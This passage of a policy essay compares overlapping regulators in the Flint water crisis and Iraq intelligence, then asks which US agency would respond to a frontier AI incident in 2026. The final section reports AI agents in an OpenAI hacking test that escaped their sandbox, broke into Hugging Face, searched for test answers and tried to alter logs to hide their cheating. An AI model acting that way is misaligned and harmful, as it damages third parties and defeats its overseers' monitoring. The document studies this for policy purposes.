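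Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician in Flint, compared young children's blood tests from before and after the city changed its water source. In her published results, the share of children with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. In the neighbourhoods with the most lead in their water, it rose from 4.0 to 10.6 per cent. A general rise in lead exposure, from old paint for example, would not easily explain the larger increase in those neighbourhoods.

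Hanna-Attisha announced her first results in September 2015. In early October, MDEQ and the state health department acknowledged the extent of the problem, and Flint went back to Detroit's water that month. The danger continued, and in November the city did not give an EPA task force the data it needed to judge whether the treatment was working.

Region 5 did not formally brief the enforcement office at EPA headquarters until September. That office recommended an emergency order, but Region 5 declined because it thought the state's efforts barred the EPA from acting. Headquarters deferred to Region 5 for four months. On January 21, 2016, EPA Administrator Gina McCarthy directed the enforcement office to issue the order. The order required Flint to keep adding corrosion inhibitors, publish its test results and, before changing its water source again, show that it had the skills and money to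 run the system safely. Hedman announced her resignation the same day.

### What the inquiries concluded

Governor Rick Snyder had appointed the five-member Flint Water Advisory Task Force in October 2015. Its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016) concluded that MDEQ bore primary responsibility for the contamination. The agency had misinterpreted the lead rule, waited months to accept the EPA's offer of lead experts and at times been dismissive of the EPA. The panel also found that the EPA's deference to MDEQ had delayed proper treatment. The panel could not compel anyone to testify, but its conclusions do not read like an attempt to protect the governor who appointed it, since they placed the main blame on state agencies and state-appointed managers.

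The EPA's inspector general was similarly critical of his own agency. In a 2016 alert, he concluded that Region 5 had enough information to issue an emergency order in June 2015. The region knew that lead was reaching people's taps, that nobody was treating the water to prevent corrosion, and that neither the state nor the city had told residents about the risk.

In a fuller report, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2018) criticised Michigan for delaying treatment and Region 5 for weak management. Region 5 had not set out clear roles or procedures for assessing risk (Wilson, *Management weakness delayed U.S. EPA Flint response*, 2018). The EPA could have withheld money from MDEQ, gone to court, revoked Michigan's primacy or imposed corrosion control itself (Route Fifty, *Delayed EPA Response to Water Crisis Increased Health Risks to Flint Residents*, 2018). The inspector general also found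 that MDEQ had not met two requirements of the lead rule (WTKR, *Watchdog says lack of EPA oversight helped cause ‘catastrophic’ Flint water crisis*, 2018).

In a declaration for a lawsuit against the EPA, Olson (2024) argued that the agency should have acted even earlier. By May 2014 it knew that Flint had changed its water source and had received complaints, and a senior Region 5 official had wondered whether the two were connected. Olson thought this should have prompted a full review, which would have uncovered the missing treatment.

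| Who judged | When the EPA should have acted | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Olson | Probably by mid-2014, and by April 2015 at the latest | Complaints soon after the change of source, which should have led to a review |
| EPA Office of Inspector General | June 2015 would have been possible | Lead in several homes, no treatment and no adequate action by the state |
| Enforcement staff at EPA headquarters | September 2015 | Region 5's first formal briefing |
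| Some Region 5 managers | Not even in January 2016 | The state was already acting |

Olson's earliest date relies most on hindsight. Complaints about colour and smell are not a clear sign of lead, and a regulator that reviewed every city after such complaints would have little time for other work. April 2015 is easier to defend, because by then MDEQ had admitted its mistake about the treatment and Region 5 knew of the lead in Walters's house.

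### How the two agencies defended themselves

The Justice Department argued that Region 5 normally tried persuasion before formal orders, and that persuasion had worked. By October 2015, Michigan had told Flint to treat its water, produced a ten-point plan that included bottled water and filters, and returned the city to Detroit's supply. Region 5 thought the plan covered "all the things we might otherwise put in 1431". Robert Kaplan, who ran the region after Hedman left, testified that the state and city had been moving "with alacrity" since August. He said the inspector general had substituted his own judgement for the region's.

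According to the filing, an order became appropriate in January because Flint had not supplied the data the EPA wanted. The EPA was also worried about bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease and about Flint's plan to change its water source again.

Deference to state action is a reasonable defence of Region 5's decision in October but a poor one for June, when the state had not yet acted. MDEQ had not agreed to any treatment and was waiting for test results due in August. The Justice Department also had a legal reason to present every delay as a policy choice, because the government is immune from damages claims over such choices.

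MDEQ argued in its defence that the lead rule gave Flint up to five years from the change of source to perfect its corrosion control. EPA headquarters gave this view some support on November 3, 2015, when it acknowledged that the rule did not specifically cover a city that stops buying treated water and switches to a new source. Davis and colleagues thought no clarification was needed, because the rule's ambiguities did not affect what MDEQ should have done in Flint. MDEQ's director, Dan Wyant, later admitted that the department had been wrong not to continue corrosion control treatment, according to the ACLU of Michigan.

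In February, MDEQ told the EPA that treatment was already in place in Flint. An honest misreading of the rule does not explain this statement, because officials who thought the city needed no treatment could have said so. They may have been misinformed. But when the EPA learned that the statement was false, MDEQ gave a different reason for the same conclusion, which looks more like defending a position than assessing a risk.

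### Cost-cutting, error and turf

Rivalry with the EPA cannot explain MDEQ's original mistake of approving untreated river water, because the EPA had not yet raised any objection.

Money better explains why Flint used the river. Snyder had declared a financial emergency in Flint in 2011 and put the city under emergency managers, state appointees who take over the powers of elected local officials. The managers chose the river as the city's water source until a new pipeline from Lake Huron was ready. Lawyers for residents and community groups said in a 2016 lawsuit that a manager had declined Detroit's offer to negotiate a short-term contract. In October 2014, members of the governor's staff suggested going back to Detroit's water. According to Davis and colleagues, the state rejected the idea because of the cost and repeated assurances that the water was safe. The terms of an April 2015 emergency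 loan then barred Flint from returning to Detroit's water without state approval.

The river water was not treated to prevent corrosion because MDEQ made technical and legal errors and the city waterworks was not ready to run its own treatment plant. Cost-cutting does not explain the omission, since Flint could have added a corrosion inhibitor without going back to Detroit.

Turf becomes a plausible explanation in 2015, when MDEQ had to respond to Del Toral. It had authority to guard, and the phrase "rogue employee" criticized the sender of the warning without addressing the lead. But if MDEQ objected to the EPA in particular, it should have been more receptive to people who could not take over its work. Davis and colleagues found that it stubbornly dismissed outsiders in general. The state health department was also reluctant to share its data on children's blood with Hanna-Attisha and Edwards.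 MDEQ seems to have been protecting its autonomy and reputation from all outsiders rather than competing with the EPA.

MDEQ also yielded to Region 5 on treatment in July, before either outside study appeared, so it did not reject everything the EPA told it. In October it went further and acknowledged how widespread the lead was. The studies may have convinced its officials, but publicity grew at the same time, and the timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

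Region 5's conduct was closer to avoiding turf, since it claimed less authority than the law gave it. Uncertainty about its powers does not seem to fully explain this, because it held to its position until January despite the recommendation from headquarters in September. The inspector general also found that the EPA had issued the vast majority of its emergency drinking water orders in Wyoming and on Native American land, where the EPA enforces the Act itself. The agency rarely issued them to cities in states with primacy.

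This pattern suggests that the EPA hesitated when an order would offend another regulator, but the law could also explain it, because the EPA can more easily show that a state has not acted where no state regulator exists. The EPA also told the inspector general that the public database he used was incomplete.

Regulators have good reasons to avoid such fights. The political scientist Manuel Teodoro told Circle of Blue that they gain little from enforcing the rules against a city as poor as Flint, while fellow officials "are going to hate you". A region that supervises six states also needs their cooperation on thousands of other water systems. Region 5's managers may have sincerely believed that staying on good terms with MDEQ would protect more people than issuing an order. Their success in July gave them some evidence for this, although by then they had known for three months that Flint's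 water was untreated.

After the 2016 alert, the EPA (2017) agreed to update its guidance on emergency orders and train staff to use them. In 2018, however, its enforcement office issued interim guidance for cases in which a state's leaders objected to federal involvement. According to the Environmental Integrity Project (2018), an environmental group, a region needed approval from the head of that office to take enforcement action in such a case but could drop it without approval. That rule would have made it easier for a manager to avoid a quarrel with a state.

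### Prosecutions and lawsuits up to 2026

Michigan prosecutors charged Snyder and eight other people, but the state Supreme Court ruled that the one-person grand jury they used was unconstitutional. In August 2026, the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, published a 105-page report defending her office's handling of the cases (House, 2026, *Dana Nessel report defends failed Flint water case. Others unready to forgive*). Nessel said there would be no state prosecutions (CBS News, *Michigan AG completes Flint water crisis criminal investigation*). In 2020, the state offered $600 million to settle residents' lawsuits.

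Residents also sued the federal government for negligence. The main dispute was whether the EPA's delay was a policy choice, for which the government would be immune. In January 2025, a federal court ruled that the delay was not a policy choice because the EPA's decisions had "involved professional and scientific judgments", according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Must Face Negligence Claims Over Flint Water Crisis Response* (2025). That September, the court allowed nine of 11 test plaintiffs to proceed in a suit for $722.4 million, according to *Judge Declines To Nix Flint Tort Claims* (Mealey's, 2025).

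The EPA lifted its emergency order in May 2025, more than nine years after issuing it. The trial of the test cases lasted more than a month and ended in March 2026. In April the judge gave the government permission to appeal the rulings on its immunity (Mealey's, *Judge Says Government May Appeal Rulings In Flint Water FTCA Lawsuit*, 2026). In May the two sides still gave sharply different accounts of the EPA's role (Dorsey, *EPA, Flint Plaintiffs Clash Over Facts After Bellwether Trial*, 2026). The government mainly blamed the state and the city.

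The plaintiffs rely partly on the Good Samaritan doctrine, under which someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. The government replies that Michigan was the main regulator and that the EPA never took over its role. If the plaintiffs win, regulators will have a stronger reason to act quickly once they intervene in another agency's problem, but they may also become more reluctant to intervene.

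## When overlapping agencies make warnings more reliable

The FDIC was able to challenge Washington Mutual's rating because two agencies had a stake in the same bank. Redundancy means giving the same task to more than one agency, by design or by accident. A second agency can catch dangers that the first one misses, and a rival may look harder for the first agency's mistakes than a friendly colleague would. Reformers often treat redundancy as waste despite these benefits.

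The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for redundancy in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The paper opens with a flight that had rudder trouble, which the pilot landed safely because other features of the aircraft made up for it. Landau thought airliners were reliable because they had so many of these backups, and that government offices needed them too. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his warning that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts".

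*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) collects further arguments for overlap. Competing agencies may produce more information, and an industry seeking lenient regulation has to win over two agencies instead of one. If the bureau responsible for offshore drilling neglected its safety rules, a Coast Guard inspector might still find the dangerous rig. The judge Richard Posner favoured diversity and competition among intelligence agencies, and in 2005 he criticised the 9/11 Commission's proposal to centralise them.

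### The arithmetic of a second agency

Suppose two agencies each miss 20 per cent of threats, and their misses are unrelated. Both will miss the same threat 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. To do as well alone, one agency would have to eliminate four-fifths of its errors, which may be much harder than setting up a second agency that is no better than the first. Even if their misses are related, the second agency helps as long as the two don't always fail together. Jonathan Bendor, the critic of Allison's models, turned Landau's idea into a formal theory in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems* and applied it to public transport in American cities.

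A second agency also adds false alarms. If each agency independently raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases with no real threat, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of them. How much harm these false alarms do depends on whether the recipient acts on one warning or waits for two. The figures below are for 2,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats.

| When the recipient acts | Threats caught | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
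|---|---|---|---|
| The only agency warns | 80 | 190 | 30% |
| Either of two agencies warns | 96 | 361 | 21% |
| Both agencies warn | 64 | 19 | 77% |

Waiting for both agencies to warn avoids most false alarms but misses more threats than relying on one agency would. A sensible recipient might therefore investigate when either agency warns and take drastic action only when both do.

The same figures show why a lone warning has so little force. When one agency warns and the other examines the case and sees nothing, the chance of a real threat is 32 in 374, or about 9 per cent. A recipient who only counts agencies will ignore nearly all such warnings, including the correct ones, and can do better only by asking which agency has the better evidence.

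### Two agencies with one source

The 4 per cent figure depends on the agencies' failures being independent. Suppose both rely on the same informant, who knows nothing about 10 per cent of threats. Each agency still misses 20 per cent overall, so it must miss one in nine of the threats the informant knows about. If those misses are independent, the two agencies together miss 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or about 11 per cent. A third agency with the same informant would reduce this only to 10.1 per cent, and adding more could never bring it below 10 per cent.

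A bad source can also cause several agencies to raise the same false alarm. Before the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, virtually all its information on Iraq's supposed mobile germ-weapon factories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The WMD Commission, which investigated the intelligence on Iraq for the president, describes the case in its *Case Study*. The Pentagon's intelligence service had sent almost 100 of Curveball's reports to other agencies. The commission also noted that frequent items in the President's Daily Brief could look like confirmation even when they came from the same source.

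Agreement between countries can mislead in the same way. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), France's initial view that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger was based on the same forged documents that the United States had.

Freeman and Rossi avoid the word "redundancy" because agencies with overlapping powers seldom duplicate each other exactly. For warnings, most of the benefit of overlap comes from these differences. If the Commerce Department and the NSA ran the same tests on frontier AI models, for instance, the second set of results would add little.

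### When a second agency makes the first work less

The arithmetic also treats each agency's error rate as fixed, although an agency may work less hard once it has a partner. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built a model in which agencies choose how hard to work and may have goals that differ from their principal's.

A second agency can make matters worse. Suppose, for example, that stopping a threat is worth 100 to each agency, whoever stops it. An agency misses 20 per cent of threats if it works hard and 50 per cent if it coasts, but working hard reduces its payoff by 20.

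- An agency on its own works hard, because this raises the chance of stopping a threat from 50 to 80 per cent, a gain worth 30.
- If there is a second agency and it coasts, hard work by the first raises the joint chance from 75 to 90 per cent, which is worth only 15.
- If the second agency works hard, the first adds even less, raising the chance from 90 to 96 per cent.

Both agencies therefore coast, and together they miss 25 per cent of threats, more than one agency would have missed alone. If hard work cost 10 instead of 20, one agency would work and the other would coast. Together they would then miss 10 per cent, less than one agency would miss alone but well above the 4 per cent in the simple calculation.

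Ting found that redundancy can help a principal whose aims differ from those of the agencies. It helps less when one agency's aims are already close to the principal's, because that agency would have done the work anyway and may now leave it to the other. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argued that abdication is the most common result of giving two agencies the same task.

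Competition for credit can restore the effort, since an agency that wants credit for a discovery has to do the work itself. But it also gives the agency a reason to withhold what it finds, as the turf war experiment by Herrera and colleagues showed. The case for rivalry is therefore stronger when agencies are looking for threats than when they need to share their findings.

### Multiple advocacy

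Even two hard-working agencies with separate sources are of little use to a leader who hears only one of them. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed that leaders turn conflict between agencies into an organised debate. The leader would make sure that each serious option had an advocate, compensate for differences in the advocates' resources, such as expertise, staff and access to the president, and look for breakdowns in the process before they distorted the choice. The result would resemble what Jost later called an integrated system.

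Disagreement between agencies does not automatically reach a leader. Under President Nixon, only the Army really wanted biological weapons, yet neither the defence secretary nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. George cites the political scientist I. M. Destler, who credited Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons largely to a new system of formal policy studies that brought the question to the president.

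A leader could instead appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, a later review of three decades of research, concluded that this helps somewhat but is hard to do well. George cites an account of Vietnam policy in which the devil's advocates became "domesticated", with their dissent expected and harmless. An agency that believes its own argument and has the staff to support it should be harder to domesticate, which may be the best reason to tolerate rival agencies. But George also expected crises to strain the system just when a leader most needs a balanced debate.

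### The aluminium tubes

In early 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb. The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets.

The Energy Department had the better evidence. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in an 81-millimetre rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Their walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, compared with 1 millimetre in the centrifuge design they most resembled. The department calculated that Iraq would need 12,000 to 16,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. Only Russia and a European consortium were known to run more than 10,000 centrifuges of any kind. A department analyst told the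 Senate Intelligence Committee that his first reaction was "we should just give them the tubes" if Iraq really meant to build centrifuges this way.

The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy Department, and both dissented in the national intelligence estimate of October 2002, a summary of the agencies' joint views. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were most likely meant for rockets and that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Overlap had therefore produced a correct warning that the main evidence for an Iraqi bomb programme was probably wrong. If the CIA had been the only agency to study the tubes, the estimate might have contained no dissent.

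A second opinion can be worse than none when the people giving it lack a crucial fact. In this case, the warning did not prevail partly because the CIA seemed to have independent confirmation. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, had judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA more confident. But the centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, in a report the analysts said they never received.

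The dissenters were also outnumbered. At the meeting to agree the estimate, the CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence service had the support of the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images, neither of which specialised in rockets or centrifuges. The key judgment began with the words "Most agencies believe" and put the Energy Department's objection in brackets. The estimate was rushed, and the State Department's separate doubts about the uranium from Niger ended up in the section on tubes by accident.

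The Energy Department agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* is too generous in describing it as the only consistent bright spot in the affair. The department relied on weaker evidence, including the Niger story, and only the State Department dissented from the overall conclusion. The Energy Department's analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding. The commission found no evidence of political pressure, but an agency can be cautious without being pressured. By agreeing with the conclusion, the Energy Department made its objection to the tubes as evidence easier to set aside.

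The CIA told senior policymakers that the agencies disagreed, but it described the rocket explanation as probably an Iraqi "cover story". Administration officials then played down the dissents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The CIA was both a party to the dispute and the agency explaining it to policymakers, which is the inequality that George wanted leaders to correct.

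The commission blamed the misjudgment of the tubes on analysts' assumptions and poor technical work, and little of this looks like a fight over turf. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused, considering them unnecessary because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to be fooled again. A better judgment about the tubes might not have prevented the war, because the estimate also credited Iraq with chemical and biological weapons.

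### Several views and one decision

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging agencies would resolve such disputes. The Department of Homeland Security combined more than 40 agencies, and disputes over drug trafficking persisted. Freeman and Rossi prefer to keep agencies separate and make them coordinate, for example by letting one agency decide but requiring it to consult others. American statutes contain several versions of this duty to consult, from weak to strong.

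| What the deciding agency must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing, but it may consult | The EPA may ask any federal agency about a pesticide it is considering for registration |
| Consult | Agencies must ask the federal wildlife services whether a major project threatens protected species |
| Answer in public | The EPA must publish timely comments from the agriculture and health departments on its pesticide rules, with its reply |
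| Follow the advice unless it conflicts with the law | The federal energy regulator must do this with other agencies' recommendations on hydropower licences |
| Obtain consent | The Interior Department needs the EPA's agreement to its rules on coal mining waste |

A duty to answer seems best suited to a disputed warning, because it keeps the dissent under consideration without giving the dissenter a veto. In 2002 it would have forced the CIA to explain in writing why tubes that matched a known rocket were probably for something else. For secret intelligence, the answer could go to the president and the congressional intelligence committees instead of the public. The stronger duty to follow advice makes sense for access to evidence. It would have required OTS to show the FDIC the loan files at Washington Mutual unless OTS could name a law against it.

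Required consultation takes time, and agencies can treat it as a formality. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate permits for power lines across federal land. Nine agencies signed an agreement in 2006, but applicants still had to go from one agency to the next, and the agencies had to negotiate a new agreement in 2009. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, adds that statutes requiring agencies to coordinate can make it less clear who answers to the president for the result.

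It is often useful for more than one agency to watch for a threat, but often not for more than one to have the power to act on it. A second agency watching brings new evidence, and whoever receives its warning can check for a false alarm before doing anything drastic. A second agency with the power to act may issue conflicting orders, or each may wait for the other, as Region 5 and Michigan's regulator did for part of 2015. *NEPA, the ESA, and the Tradeoffs of Interagency Coordination* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2019) similarly recommends assessing shared authority separately for each function.

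Having several agencies look for the same threat does not help if each has only a fragment of the evidence. The CIA and the FBI each had too little evidence about al-Mihdhar to reach a conclusion that the other could check. Adding agencies can also do harm if every new reader of a secret report increases the risk to its source.

Requiring two agencies to agree before either acts is worthwhile when a wrong action would be disastrous and hard to reverse. The requirement makes a mistaken attack less likely, but it also delays the response to a real threat.

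A second agency also needs some power to act when the first will not. If only one agency had been allowed to decide, only a court or a political leader could have overruled OTS or Michigan's regulator. A reserve power with a clear trigger, such as a missed deadline for answering a warning, would leave one agency in charge most of the time. It would work only if the second agency were more willing to use its power than the FDIC was to use its own.

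## Which US agency would respond to a frontier AI incident

Overlapping agencies work best when many can watch for a threat and one can act on it. By late 2026, several US agencies could test a frontier AI model, but none had a clear general power to make its developer switch it off. Most would learn of a danger only if the developer or a victim chose to tell them.

### Powers to test, to be told and to compel

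An agency responding to an AI incident may need to test the model, receive a report of what happened, and compel the developer to act. US agencies hold different combinations of these powers. The table is based on two presidential documents from June 2026 and a guide from the same month, Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Horizon places technical experts in government.

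| Body | Can it test a model? | What would it be told? | Can it compel a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Yes, under voluntary agreements | What developers choose to share | No |
| NSA | Yes, for hacking ability | What developers choose to share, plus its own intelligence | No |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps to design the tests | Software flaws that companies report voluntarily | No, only civilian federal agencies |
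| Treasury | Helps to design the tests | Software flaws that companies report voluntarily | Neither document lets it |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Yes, including in classified facilities | What willing companies share | No |
| FBI | No | Crimes that victims report | Yes, to produce evidence, through the courts |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | No | What exporters disclose | Yes, over exports |
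| White House offices | No | Whatever companies and agencies brief them on | No, they coordinate agencies |

CAISI has the broadest testing remit. It also chairs a taskforce for joint tests of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the government standards agency that is CAISI's parent. But in November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* called CAISI "tiny" and reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and had staff reporting to the White House. Britain's AI Security Institute has a more visible public role. For example, when OpenAI (2026) explained a serious incident that July, it used a chart from the British institute to illustrate the hacking ability of current models.

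### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The hacking ability of Anthropic's AI model Mythos had alarmed officials that spring, and the order is almost entirely about hacking.

Section 2, on defending computer systems, directs CISA to issue binding directives to civilian agencies and to help local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools. Section 2(d) puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily work with the government to find software flaws and distribute patches.

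Section 3, which covers the models, assigns the work to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only consulted.

- Section 3(a) requires a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack, and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director.
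- Section 3(b) requires a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.
- Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for compulsory licences or permits.

The 30 days come before the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, so the government would see a covered model first. A developer can also offer less time, or none.

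Section 3(a) is slightly unclear about whether the NSA's director only sets the threshold or also decides which models exceed it. Horizon's guide and Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, both assume that the director decides on each model. Koopman objected that companies can neither see nor contest the benchmark, according to Breaking Defense (2026). He is right that a company cannot opt out of the label. But the order does not require the developer of a covered model to do anything, so any harm from the label would come from how customers or other agencies reacted to it.

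The disclaimer in section 3(c) is also narrower than it looks, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control, which the Commerce Department used against a frontier model later that June.

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the tests or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the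 framework addressed incidents.

### The companion memorandum

Three days after the order, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in military and intelligence work. Its 15 addressees include the FBI director and the National Cyber Director but not the Commerce Secretary.

Section 4(c) gave the Defense Department, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA until early October to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American AI. The partners may share intelligence about threats, run joint mock attacks, vet staff and improve the security of data centres. None of the four is in charge, and they must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable", which allows the kind of competition that Busuioc found around Europol. Section 5(e) also requires several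 agencies to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks in national security work.

The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures or data losses in AI systems, whether accidental or deliberate. The public text never uses the term again and so does not assign the job to anyone. A classified annex, due in early September, may assign it. Even then, the definition fits a military system that breaks down or leaks data better than it fits an AI agent that works properly and attacks someone else.

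### A test shows dangerous biological ability

Suppose tests before a model's release show that the model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. The developer would usually learn this first, from its own tests, but CAISI might if the developer had given it access to the model.

CAISI could then consult its taskforce, which includes the National Institutes of Health and Energy Department laboratories, whose scientists could judge whether the result was real. The structure works reasonably well up to this point, if the developer cooperates. The NSA's designation would add little, because the benchmark in the order measures only hacking, so a model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking might never become a covered frontier model.

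If the developer released the model anyway, no agency would clearly have the power to stop it. BIS might restrict exports, but export controls are meant to limit foreign access, so they are a poor fit for a danger inside the United States. Neither presidential document gives the health department a role. A president might find an emergency power in some other statute, but neither document names one.

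A developer would probably listen if government scientists warned that its model could help start an epidemic. If it resisted, the reason would more likely be honest disagreement than defiance, since it might argue that the test exaggerated what a novice could do. Agreed tests would make these disputes easier to settle. In October 2026, the company Scale published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

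Horizon's guide predicts that a biological scare would bring in offices with experience of biological incidents. The Treasury's role grew in much the same way after Mythos. The offices brought in for a biological scare would be working out who was in charge during the emergency, when agencies have the most reason to claim tasks that will bring credit and avoid those that will bring blame.

### AI agents break into another company

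In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks by themselves. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share AI models. OpenAI had asked them to exploit software flaws, but they looked for the test's answers instead. OpenAI had removed some safeguards to measure their full ability, and had kept them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access.

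The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to agents misusing a shared software store; they let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the store and shuts it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt store |
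| July 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, which it has reported to law enforcement |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI receives a new alert and connects its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, but did not know whose model was behind it. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), someone notified the FBI before OpenAI noticed the hacking. The FBI could therefore have known about the attack without knowing who was responsible, while OpenAI had known since July 5 that its agents were breaking into its own systems. OpenAI linked the two on July 20, when it found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company.

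Washington's public response was mostly requests for information. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was briefed and was "monitoring" the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and that lawmakers called its strategy "ad-hoc".

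The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing on July 31, in a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026).

State officials used stronger legal tools. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the breach, Stan (2026) reported in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

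OpenAI blocked the test on July 20 and stopped all use and training of the main model involved on July 25. It is hard to find a federal agency that could have ordered it to do either. CISA's binding directives apply to civilian federal agencies. The FBI can investigate, and section 4 of the executive order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, so it fits a criminal using an AI tool better than a company whose AI agents acted without instructions.

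The 30-day access arrangement would probably not have helped, because the 30 days come before a planned release and the model that did most of the hacking was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer can ask about any model under development, but doing so is voluntary. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien note that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents involving them. They propose extending the framework to cover the point when a company begins using a model internally.

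### Whether OpenAI had to report the escape

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which the three laws define identically. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubt that the definition covered the Hugging Face breach. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury or more than a billion dollars of damage. The fourth applies only if all of these are true:

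- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI later reported that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to hide their cheating, which makes the first condition easier to meet. The second is arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment. The third is still doubtful, since the damage was limited and nobody was hurt.

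A company would have to investigate to tell whether such a definition applied, and by then a warning might come too late. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of anything unexpected that reveals an advanced ability or a security failure. Because a rule that broad could overwhelm officials with trivial reports, they suggest a short notice with details to follow, and periodic reports for less urgent matters. They also criticise some state laws for restricting what a state may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, because a state agency may lack both the expertise and the authority to act on what it learns.

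There is no public evidence that rivalry between agencies delayed the response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's staff had the early signs but underestimated them, and no agency had a clear right to be told about them. If the company had been required to report the July 5 compromise, an agency with the right expertise might have asked it to keep the tests switched off. OpenAI switched the tests back on, and the agents reached the internet one day later.

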